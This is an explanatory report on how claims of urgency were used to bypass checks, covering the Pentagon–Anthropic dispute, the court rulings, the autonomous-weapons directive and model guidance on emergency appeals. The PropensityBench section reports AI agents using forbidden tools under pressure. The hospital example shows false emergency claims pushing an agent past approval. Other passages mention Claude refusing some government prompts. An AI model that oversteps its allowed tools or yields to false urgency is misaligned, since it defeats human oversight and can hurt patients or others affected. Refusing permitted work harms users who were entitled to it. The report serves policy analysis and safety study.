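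The government did not show the Supreme Court evidence that undercut its claim of urgency. General John DeWitt, who ordered the removal of Japanese Americans, wrote in the first version of his official report that a lack of time was not the reason for treating them all alike. He believed that nobody could separate the loyal from the disloyal, however long they took. War Department officials had the passage changed and the Army burned copies of the original, while government lawyers told the Court that there had been too little time for hearings. The researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found a surviving copy in the National Archives in the early 1980s. It helped persuade federal courts to overturn wartime convictions about forty years after the Supreme Court had accepted that time was short.

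## How was urgency argued in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic?

The Pentagon argued urgency twice in its dispute with Anthropic. During contract talks, officials argued that the company's limits on its AI model, Claude, could delay the military's response to a missile attack. When the talks failed, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, cited an urgent national security interest and excluded Anthropic from defense work before the company could respond. The two claims need separate evidence, because how fast a missile arrives doesn't affect how long an official can spend hearing a supplier's objections.

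### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin writes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. The Pentagon policy allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives a possible example of autonomous warfare, in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike on its own.

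In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

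Anthropic's limits were contract terms. They differed from a warrant requirement because no law required the Pentagon to ask the company's permission before a military operation. But waiting for a supplier's permission can take too long, just as waiting for a judge's can.

### The missile question

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, led the talks and tested Anthropic's limits with hypothetical attacks. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Amodei's answer to one of them outraged Michael. A defense official gave The Washington Post a similar account, which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported that Michael later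 gave his own version on a podcast. He gave another in a court declaration dated March 24, which Lin quotes.

| Who gave the account | When the exchange took place | Scenario | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration (Albergotti) | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles heading for the United States | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack |
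| A defense official (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | January 2026 | An intercontinental ballistic missile | "You could call us and we'd work it out" |
| Michael, on the podcast (SecurityWeek) | During three months of talks | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to respond | "OK, we'll give you an exception for that" |
| Michael, in his declaration (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) | December 4, 2025 | Not given in the passage Lin quotes | The Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception |

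The line about calling Anthropic is the official's paraphrase of Amodei. An Anthropic spokesman called this account "patently false" and said every version of the contract language the company proposed would have allowed Claude to support "missile defense and similar uses". On February 24, Amodei repeated to Hegseth that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defense.

The accounts disagree about the date, the weapon and, most importantly, Amodei's answer, but it may be possible to reconcile them. Amodei could have said that the Pentagon should call about uses that no exception covered, and Michael could have thought this included missiles. Or Amodei could have answered carelessly in December, and the company could have written a proper exception afterwards. Both explanations are guesses, but Michael's own podcast account supports Anthropic's most important claim, that it agreed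 to an exception for the missile case.

The Pentagon and Anthropic can agree on a written exception months before any missile is launched, much as a navy settles its rules of engagement. Michael's objection would be unanswerable if Anthropic's terms had required a phone call during the attack, because an officer would have 90 seconds to reach someone at the company, explain the situation and get a decision, with no time left to act on it. The missile example is therefore an argument against real-time approval, but it does not show that the contract had to allow every lawful use.

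Michael gave a better reason on the podcast. After asking about the missile, he asked about a drone swarm, and Anthropic offered an exception for that too. He concluded that exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. A Pentagon official made a similar point to Albergotti: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

This is the usual weakness of approving uses in advance, and a general exception for defense against any incoming attack would reduce it. Anthropic's phrase "similar uses" suggests it was willing to move partway toward such an exception, although lawyers could easily disagree about what counts as similar.

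The 20-year horizon also weakens the claim of urgency. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, ran for two years, so the two sides could have added new uses at each renewal. Michael might reply that he would have to bargain with the company again each time, and he called the earlier talks "interminable". That is a fair complaint about depending on a difficult supplier, but months of negotiation are a different problem from having only seconds to act in battle.

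### Which disputed uses leave no time?

Missile defense has the shortest decision window of the uses in dispute, but it is also one of the least troubling uses of autonomous weapons. Michael himself called an automatic counterattack on a missile low-risk, because it would take place in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". His other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Both examples show why a weapon might need to act quickly, but because the targets are machines, they are poor evidence that Claude should be allowed to kill people without a human decision.

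A harder case would be a battle between swarms of armed drones, in which a human operator could not approve each shot in time. Michael wants such weapons because rivals like China could build them. If an enemy swarm leaves five seconds to respond and a person needs 20, the military has to automate the response or lose. But Amodei objected that current AI is unreliable. The need for speed does not make it less likely to pick the wrong target and kill the wrong people.

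The two sides also had time to argue about autonomous weapons before any battle. Michael said that he needed a partner for them because "someday it'll be real", and that early versions were beginning to appear. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. If that was true, Anthropic's ban would not have slowed anything the Pentagon was then planning.

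The Pentagon could answer that vague terms cause delay even when nobody intends to break them. Suppose an officer wants Claude to rank targets for a strike that a human will approve. He thinks the contract allows this, but his lawyer worries that the approval will be too hasty to count as a human decision. They could lose an hour arguing over its wording. The remedy would be to write clearer terms and let the Pentagon's lawyers decide doubtful cases in an emergency, with Anthropic free to object afterwards.

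None of the reported hypotheticals concerned mass surveillance of Americans, so it needs a different argument. Some surveillance is urgent. If the military learned that a man in Ohio planned to attack a base within the hour, it would want to immediately search all the data it could get on him. But a search for one suspect is not mass surveillance, and even if it relied on a bulk database like the NSA's telephone records, the decision to build the database would not have been urgent.

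Michael's stated complaint about surveillance was not about urgency. He said Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to "bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI. (Anthropic has disputed parts of his account of the talks.) His best argument is that if the law lets the government gather public information, a software company should not forbid it. Amodei answers that the law dates from before AI could combine scattered public facts about millions of people. They disagree about whether the law is adequate, and Congress could settle that question without rushing.

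### A supplier's veto

Pentagon officials also objected to Anthropic having any say in military operations. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that other AI companies "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Three days later he wrote that Anthropic's true objective was to seize such a veto. Amodei maintained that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

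The Pentagon's objection to a veto would apply even if Anthropic answered its calls instantly and always agreed. Officials who don't want a judge to be able to refuse them have a similar objection, but the Pentagon's is easier to defend. Congress gives surveillance court judges the power to refuse, while Amodei has it because he runs a company, and voters cannot remove him. Someone could reasonably accept the court's veto and reject his.

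A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from another supplier. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, though some were not yet ready for classified work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the solution was to cancel the contract. Lawfare, a legal publication that Albergotti cites, argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than a defense secretary and a chief executive.

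### What if the model refuses?

The Pentagon has a stronger argument about speed, which applies even if nobody has to make a phone call. In an emergency, a commander can break a contract and leave the legal dispute for later, but has no similar way around software that won't work.

The two courts that heard the case disagreed about the risk that Claude would stop working because someone at Anthropic disapproved of an operation. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it, could not see the military's prompts to Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On these facts, such disapproval would not stop Claude from working.

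The D.C. Circuit emphasized that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage".

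Both accounts are partly true. The government relied heavily on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon had its own version, and Anthropic's monitoring of it could record a risk score but not block anything. But Anthropic had also trained that version to follow certain values, so it could still refuse requests.

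A refusal during a missile attack could be disastrous, but the military should test for one before it relies on the system. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before deployment with prompts that imitate real uses, and it could include a thousand simulated missile attacks. Tests can miss rare failures, and at the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, so switching to a competitor would not remove the danger of an unexpected failure.

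The courts also disagreed about an incident that officials described as a warning sign. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The D.C. Circuit called this a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use, and said it left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it. Neither court said the question delayed the operation.

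### Skipping the notice

The government excluded Anthropic under two laws, one of which explicitly provides for urgency. That law, section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, is part of a 2018 act on supply chain security and lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier whose technology endangers national security. The agency head must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Before making that finding, the agency head must normally notify the supplier and let it respond.

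Under section 4713(c), he may "temporarily delay" the notice if he determines that an urgent national security interest requires him to act immediately. He must then give the supplier notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent matter. This procedure resembles an emergency authorization under FISA but has looser safeguards. The official taking the action also decides whether the matter is urgent, he has no fixed deadline like FISA's seven days, and no judge reviews the decision unless the supplier sues.

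The other law, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. It requires the Secretary to consult other officials, consider less intrusive measures and explain the decision to Congress, but not to give the supplier advance notice.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" |
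| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directs the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk |
| March 2 | Michael completes a four-page memo on the risk |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal determination and finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives notice |
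| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The urgency finding was part of the section 4713 determination, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The United States had been at war with Iran since February 28, and the military was using Claude in that war. This is the best evidence that the Pentagon had little time. An official who honestly believed a supplier might interfere with his software would have more reason to fear this during a war.

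However, Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24 and ordered it on February 27, before the war began. The Pentagon had also accepted the two restrictions for about two years and had been negotiating over them since the fall. The war could have made an existing worry more urgent, but it cannot have been the original reason for the designation.

### What the 180 days show

Removing Claude could have been urgent even though the order allowed 180 days for it. The military had built Claude deeply into its classified systems, and removing it suddenly in the middle of a war could have done more harm than leaving it in. The 180 days were also a maximum, so officials could remove Claude from the most sensitive systems first.

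The 180-day phase-out helps show what the Pentagon could have feared. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. If he thought this might happen any day, relying on Claude for six more months would have alarmed him, and the removal order would probably have included emergency protections. The long phase-out makes more sense if the Pentagon was worried about future versions of Claude. But the Pentagon decides when to install new versions, so it could have refused them while it heard Anthropic's side.

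A hearing might have delayed the removal by only a month. If Hegseth had given Anthropic 30 days to respond before the removal began, the same time it had to appeal afterwards, the deadline would have moved from September 1 to October 1. To justify skipping the hearing, the Pentagon would have to explain why it could accept the risk for six months but not for a seventh.

The Pentagon could try to show urgency by pointing to its contractors, who might have kept building Claude into new military systems during those 30 days. It argued in court that its ordinary purchasing powers did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to cover it. Even if the Pentagon was right, it could have asked contractors to hold off on new uses of Claude for a month, a much smaller step than a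 permanent exclusion.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lin's court heard the case about the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, which also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On March 26 she temporarily blocked all three. In her ruling, excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that the measures did not appear to address the government's stated security concerns. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to switch to another supplier by lawful means.

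The judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. On the constitutional right to due process, she started from the rule that the government must hear someone before it finally takes away an important right or interest, unless there are exigent circumstances. Her example of a genuine emergency was freezing the money of a suspected terrorist group, because the group could move the money if the government gave notice first.

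A similar argument might apply to a saboteur, since a warning could prompt him to strike. That argument would have been hard to make about Anthropic, because Hegseth had threatened the company directly and then announced the designation on social media. The government gave Lin no evidence that it had to withhold notice to protect sensitive information. It later filed all its supporting documents on the court's public docket.

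Lin found that the government had shown no urgency of any other kind. Anthropic could not tamper with the models the Pentagon was already using, and the Pentagon controlled when it would install new ones. In a declaration on March 17, Michael made the government's claim about interference during an operation. The government had dropped it by March 24, when he discussed only the risk from updates.

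She also thought a hearing would have been useful because Anthropic could easily have corrected what she called a "core misunderstanding" of how its technology worked. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon objected to its contract terms, but it did not learn the factual basis for the designation until it sued. A company can argue about contract terms for months without knowing that officials think it can secretly switch off their software.

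Lin also concluded that the official reasons appeared pretextual. No government document had raised a supply chain concern about Anthropic before February 27, and Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Lin found it hard to reconcile that email with Michael's warning that Anthropic was a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. She decided that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

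The government told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. A new contract would not have removed that danger, so it is hard to see why Michael wanted one. The email could be more innocent if the Pentagon's real worry was the restrictions, because a deal that removed them would also have removed the danger, but that is not the fear the government described to the court.

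Lin also noted that her injunction had been in place for more than five months and that the government had not shown that ending the designation would cause any harm. This point is weaker, because the section 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout that time and kept Anthropic out of much of the same work. There may have been no harm only because the Pentagon still had the protection it wanted.

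### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

Challenges to a section 4713 exclusion go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 three judges there refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, but they agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

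That comparison is somewhat persuasive, since a company that loses contracts can sometimes win them back. But it was a reason for the court not to interfere during the war before it had studied the case. It does not show that Hegseth lacked the time on March 3 to let Anthropic respond.

On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas section 3252 requires an adversary, which helps explain how Anthropic could win under section 3252 and lose under section 4713. The majority read "manipulate" to include Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude, and considered the company's good intentions irrelevant.

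It explains less about due process, since both courts applied the same constitutional guarantee to notices Anthropic received on the same day. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly notified it of the exclusion and the reasons, and then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. Lin thought a chance to object afterwards was not enough without a real emergency. She relied on several of the D.C. Circuit's own decisions, including one from August about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". In that case the court had required advance notice because the government had not shown a particular need for urgency.

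Katsas's summary of the ruling does not define an "urgent national security interest", and the majority may not have needed a definition to reject Anthropic's complaint about the missing notice. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition says the majority treated the procedural shortfalls as harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If that description is right, this part of the ruling did not depend on how much time Hegseth had, so it should not be cited as proof that he had no time.

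The reasoning about harmless errors is plausible if the case was really about the contract. Anthropic had explained its position for months and Hegseth had rejected it, so one more letter might have changed nothing. The reasoning is less convincing if the case was about sabotage, because Anthropic had not had a chance to answer that accusation. It could also reward officials for making up their minds early, since it is easier to say a hearing would have made no difference when the official was already determined. Lin rejected a similar argument about section 3252, writing that Hegseth's commitment to his decision did not rule out that better information could change his mind.

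Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the passages MeriTalk quotes, she objected to how broadly the majority read the law, not to Hegseth's haste. She wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat. In her view, Congress passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

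On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued, among other things, that Hegseth bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a response, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions broad enough for the full court, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

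In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, a commentary of November 20, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision by then. In the meantime, the section 4713 exclusion remained in force, while Lin's ruling barred the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation.

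## What do the rules for AI say about urgency?

Anthropic's contract was one limit on military use of AI. The Pentagon has also had its own rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, and they let officials waive the main check when the need is urgent. Civilian agencies also have a waiver, and AI companies tell their models how to respond when someone claims an emergency.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

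The Department of Defense sets its rules for autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

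These officials check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to bystanders, and that it will break off an attack or ask for instructions if it can't finish within the intended time and area.

Reviewers approve a weapon's design, not each shot, so they usually have months or years to decide before soldiers need the weapon.

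The directive also exempts some weapons that must react quickly from the senior review. A system that defends a base or a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks" is exempt if an operator supervises it and it targets objects, not people. War on the Rocks, a defense publication, points out that such systems have existed for decades and argues that ordinary review keeps them safe. Emil Michael's example of a laser that shoots down drones over sleeping soldiers would probably qualify. This exemption is standing, but it is easy to defend because nearly every attack it covers is urgent. Officials are supposed to document that a weapon belongs in the exempt category before development and again before fielding.

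### The waiver for "urgent military need"

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for weapons that do need it. The waiver clause has changed since the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Who may request it | Two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any one of three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman |
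| Who grants it | Deputy Secretary | Deputy Secretary |
| Legal review | Expressly excluded from the waiver | Not mentioned in the waiver clause |

The missing words about legal review probably loosen the rules only slightly, because the 2023 waiver covers only the senior review. A separate paragraph requires a legal review whenever the military services buy or modify an autonomous weapon, and the testing requirements, in another part of the directive, also stay in force. But a waiver does remove the senior officials' duty to verify that the weapon's developers did the testing and legal work properly.

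The directive defines "failure" and "fielding" but not "urgent military need". It also doesn't require the Deputy Secretary to find that the review would take too long, which is the central test in FISA's emergency clause. If a weapon were ready, an enemy offensive were 30 days away and the review took 60 days, a waiver would be reasonable, and officials could finish the review while soldiers used the weapon. But the waiver clause doesn't require a later review or set an expiry date, so a waiver granted for one offensive could last for the life of the weapon.

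Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole, but people outside the department can't easily tell how much officials use it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. According to Breaking Defense (2023), this meant either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, in which case the waiver had hardly mattered, or that any which did had received a waiver, in which case waivers had replaced the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has continued to say little about how it applies the directive.

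The directive's 2023 wording may change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

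The same presidential memorandum has a more careful waiver for a less dangerous subject, government contracts. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), officials can waive this requirement for at most a year and must report the waiver to two of the President's advisers. The weapons directive's waiver clause has neither safeguard.

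The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

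### When speed becomes the policy

The directive treats urgency as an exception, but the strategy memo that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, which ordered "any lawful use" clauses, treats it as the normal condition. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, describes military AI as a race that will continue "for the foreseeable future". Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not reliably do what its users intend.

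One reason he gives is that commercial AI is improving so quickly that models only months old may already be out of date, so he wants the newest ones in use within 30 days of their public release. He also thinks the United States will waste its advantages in computing power, investment and combat data if soldiers can't use them, and that small teams learn faster by experimenting than by planning.

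These are respectable reasons to want a faster bureaucracy. If security approval for a translation tool takes a year, soldiers may have to use a worse one in the meantime, and some may die as a result. The memo also requires officials to measure how long deployment takes, which could produce the figures on approval time that were hard to find for the surveillance program.

But Hegseth's comparison of risks cannot hold for every system. A chatbot that drafts supply forms can make mistakes that a clerk will catch, but a weapon that picks its own targets can kill the wrong people before anyone notices. The sensible answer is probably different for each, but the memo's answer is the same for both.

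The memo lists "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including obstacles in data sharing, contracting, testing and certification, and the security approvals that software needs to run on military networks. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Hegseth signed the memo seven weeks before the war with Iran began. He asked officials to assume an emergency for planning purposes, regardless of the facts about a particular project.

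A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memo does not require the board to find that a particular project is urgent, nor does it require a public list of waivers, an end date or a later review.

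A board that meets once a month is also poorly suited to real emergencies. A unit that needs software by Friday may have to wait three weeks for the next meeting. The board is better suited to removing requirements that have built up over the years. That may be useful work, but then the department should defend each waiver by explaining why the requirement isn't worth keeping.

Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so the board's power, read literally, could extend to it. The memo does not explain how that power fits with the directive's own waiver, which belongs to the Deputy Secretary. Congress could settle the matter by writing the senior review into law, beyond the board's power. A Senate panel has approved rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

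Some of the Pentagon's AI oversight is already weak. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the military's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials for four of the projects said the requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials for three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

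The GAO also found that the office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Project officials said more access to experts would help them. If compliance is slow in a department that leaves such jobs empty, the cause is its own staffing.

### Making the review faster

The Pentagon took a different approach to weapons that shoot down drones. On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo that mostly shortens checks instead of waiving them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. One military service can't repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed. When tests suggest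 the risk is low or manageable, officials will give interim or time-limited approval while they complete the paperwork. If an office hasn't answered a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's staff.

Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so some of these details may have changed.

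The September memo addresses the wait directly, and the interim approvals work much like an emergency authorization. But the memo has a weakness, because it puts more pressure on officials who refuse requests than on those who approve them. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, while ExecutiveGov's account mentions no similar duty for approvals. A tired reviewer who is unsure about a request therefore has a reason to approve it, and the department will learn more about unnecessary refusals than about careless approvals.

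### Waivers in civilian agencies

Civilian agencies follow the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an Office of Management and Budget memorandum known as M-25-21. It doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system. For "high-impact" AI, whose decisions can significantly affect the public, agencies must follow minimum practices such as testing before deployment, monitoring and human oversight. They had a year to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

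An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Urgency is not a listed ground, though an agency could argue that a slow test would hold up critical work.

The Chief AI Officer's job includes promoting the use of AI, so the person who grants the waiver has some interest in granting it. The main safeguard is publicity. The agency must track its waivers centrally, report them to OMB and release them publicly, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. If an agency waives the same test five times, outsiders can at least ask whether the test is badly designed or the agency is avoiding it, which they can't do with the Pentagon's waivers.

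That difference could narrow. Trump's June 2026 memorandum also ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems and replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Small Wars Journal's summary indicates the new policy should be consistent with the civilian rules where possible. Publishing a waiver for a secret weapon could help an enemy, but the Pentagon could still send the waiver to the congressional committees that oversee classified programs.

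### What developers tell their models

A person may also claim urgency directly to a model to get it to skip a rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells Claude to treat appeals to special authority or urgency with skepticism, and often as a reason to report a concern. This advice is part of the guidance on working with other AI agents, which may relay approvals that nobody gave. Claude should also distrust unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, so it may not fully describe a version built for the military.

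OpenAI's equivalent document, *Model Spec* (2025), relies more on who gives the instruction. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that built the application, then the user's. A user cannot override a higher rule by claiming that thousands of people will die unless the model complies.

The two approaches will often lead to the same answer, but urgency is itself a warning sign under Anthropic's, while under OpenAI's it mostly doesn't affect who has authority. Both companies still want their models to help in a real emergency, for instance by giving basic safety information to someone in danger.

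Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order drugs and requires a pharmacist to approve dangerous doses. Someone types that a patient will die in ten minutes unless the agent skips the approval. The agent can't see the patient or ask a nurse in person. Refusing could kill the patient if the message is true, but obeying could also kill the patient if the message is a mistake. The agent will probably treat similar messages similarly, so if claiming an emergency works once, anyone who learns this can do it again.

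The hospital can reduce this problem by giving the doctor on duty an override code that the agent can check, and by having a pharmacist review every use of it the next morning. The agent then needs to verify only the doctor's authority, and people who can investigate decide later whether there was an emergency. Making the agent more skeptical or more trusting will not solve the problem.

### AI agents under deadline pressure

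Written instructions are useful only if models follow them under pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi, McAvoy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,874 simulated scenarios in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each model had a task, a permitted tool and a tool it had been told not to use. The permitted tool failed to do the job, and the researchers gradually increased the pressure through deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources or threats to the model itself.

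Across about a dozen models, the agents used the forbidden tool in roughly 47 percent of scenarios under pressure, compared with about 19 percent without pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate under pressure, at 10.5 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79 percent. These averages combine all the kinds of pressure, so they don't isolate the effect of a deadline. The large gap between models suggests that training or design greatly affects how often agents give in.

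The 47 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often a military or civilian AI agent would break its rules. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse. The tools were simulated, and a model that recognizes a test might behave more carefully, or take the rules less seriously because nothing is at stake. The scenarios were also built to make the permitted route fail, whereas in an office or a command center it may usually work.

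The comparison between pressure and no pressure is more relevant to official use, because a deadline in a prompt is easy to write and may be false. An agency that expects its staff to work in a hurry should test its AI agents with realistic deadlines and a lawful emergency route, to see whether they use that route. It should also build important limits into the system's permissions, for example by preventing the agent from sending an order without a valid approval code, even when a message claims there is a deadline.

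## How can a demand for unchecked AI be tested?

An AI system is unchecked if nobody outside the chain of command of the officials using it can enforce limits on its use. When officials say they need such a system because outside approval is too slow, they are usually talking about future emergencies, so nobody can yet check whether they are right. The earlier cases suggest eight questions that help tell a real shortage of time from an excuse, though an honest official can still do badly on some of them.

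### Eight questions

One test is whether approval takes longer than the time available to act. Officials who suffer from delay should be able to show how long they waited and when the chance to act passed. For a new AI system, they can log both times in a three-month trial. If most approvals take ten minutes but those at 3 a.m. take two hours, an average will hide the cases that matter.

*Did officials try the emergency authorization?* Officials who have to act tonight will normally try the fastest lawful route. If they never tried it, they are guessing about how slow it is. Sometimes that guess is safe, as when the route takes a day and the phone call at issue lasts four minutes.

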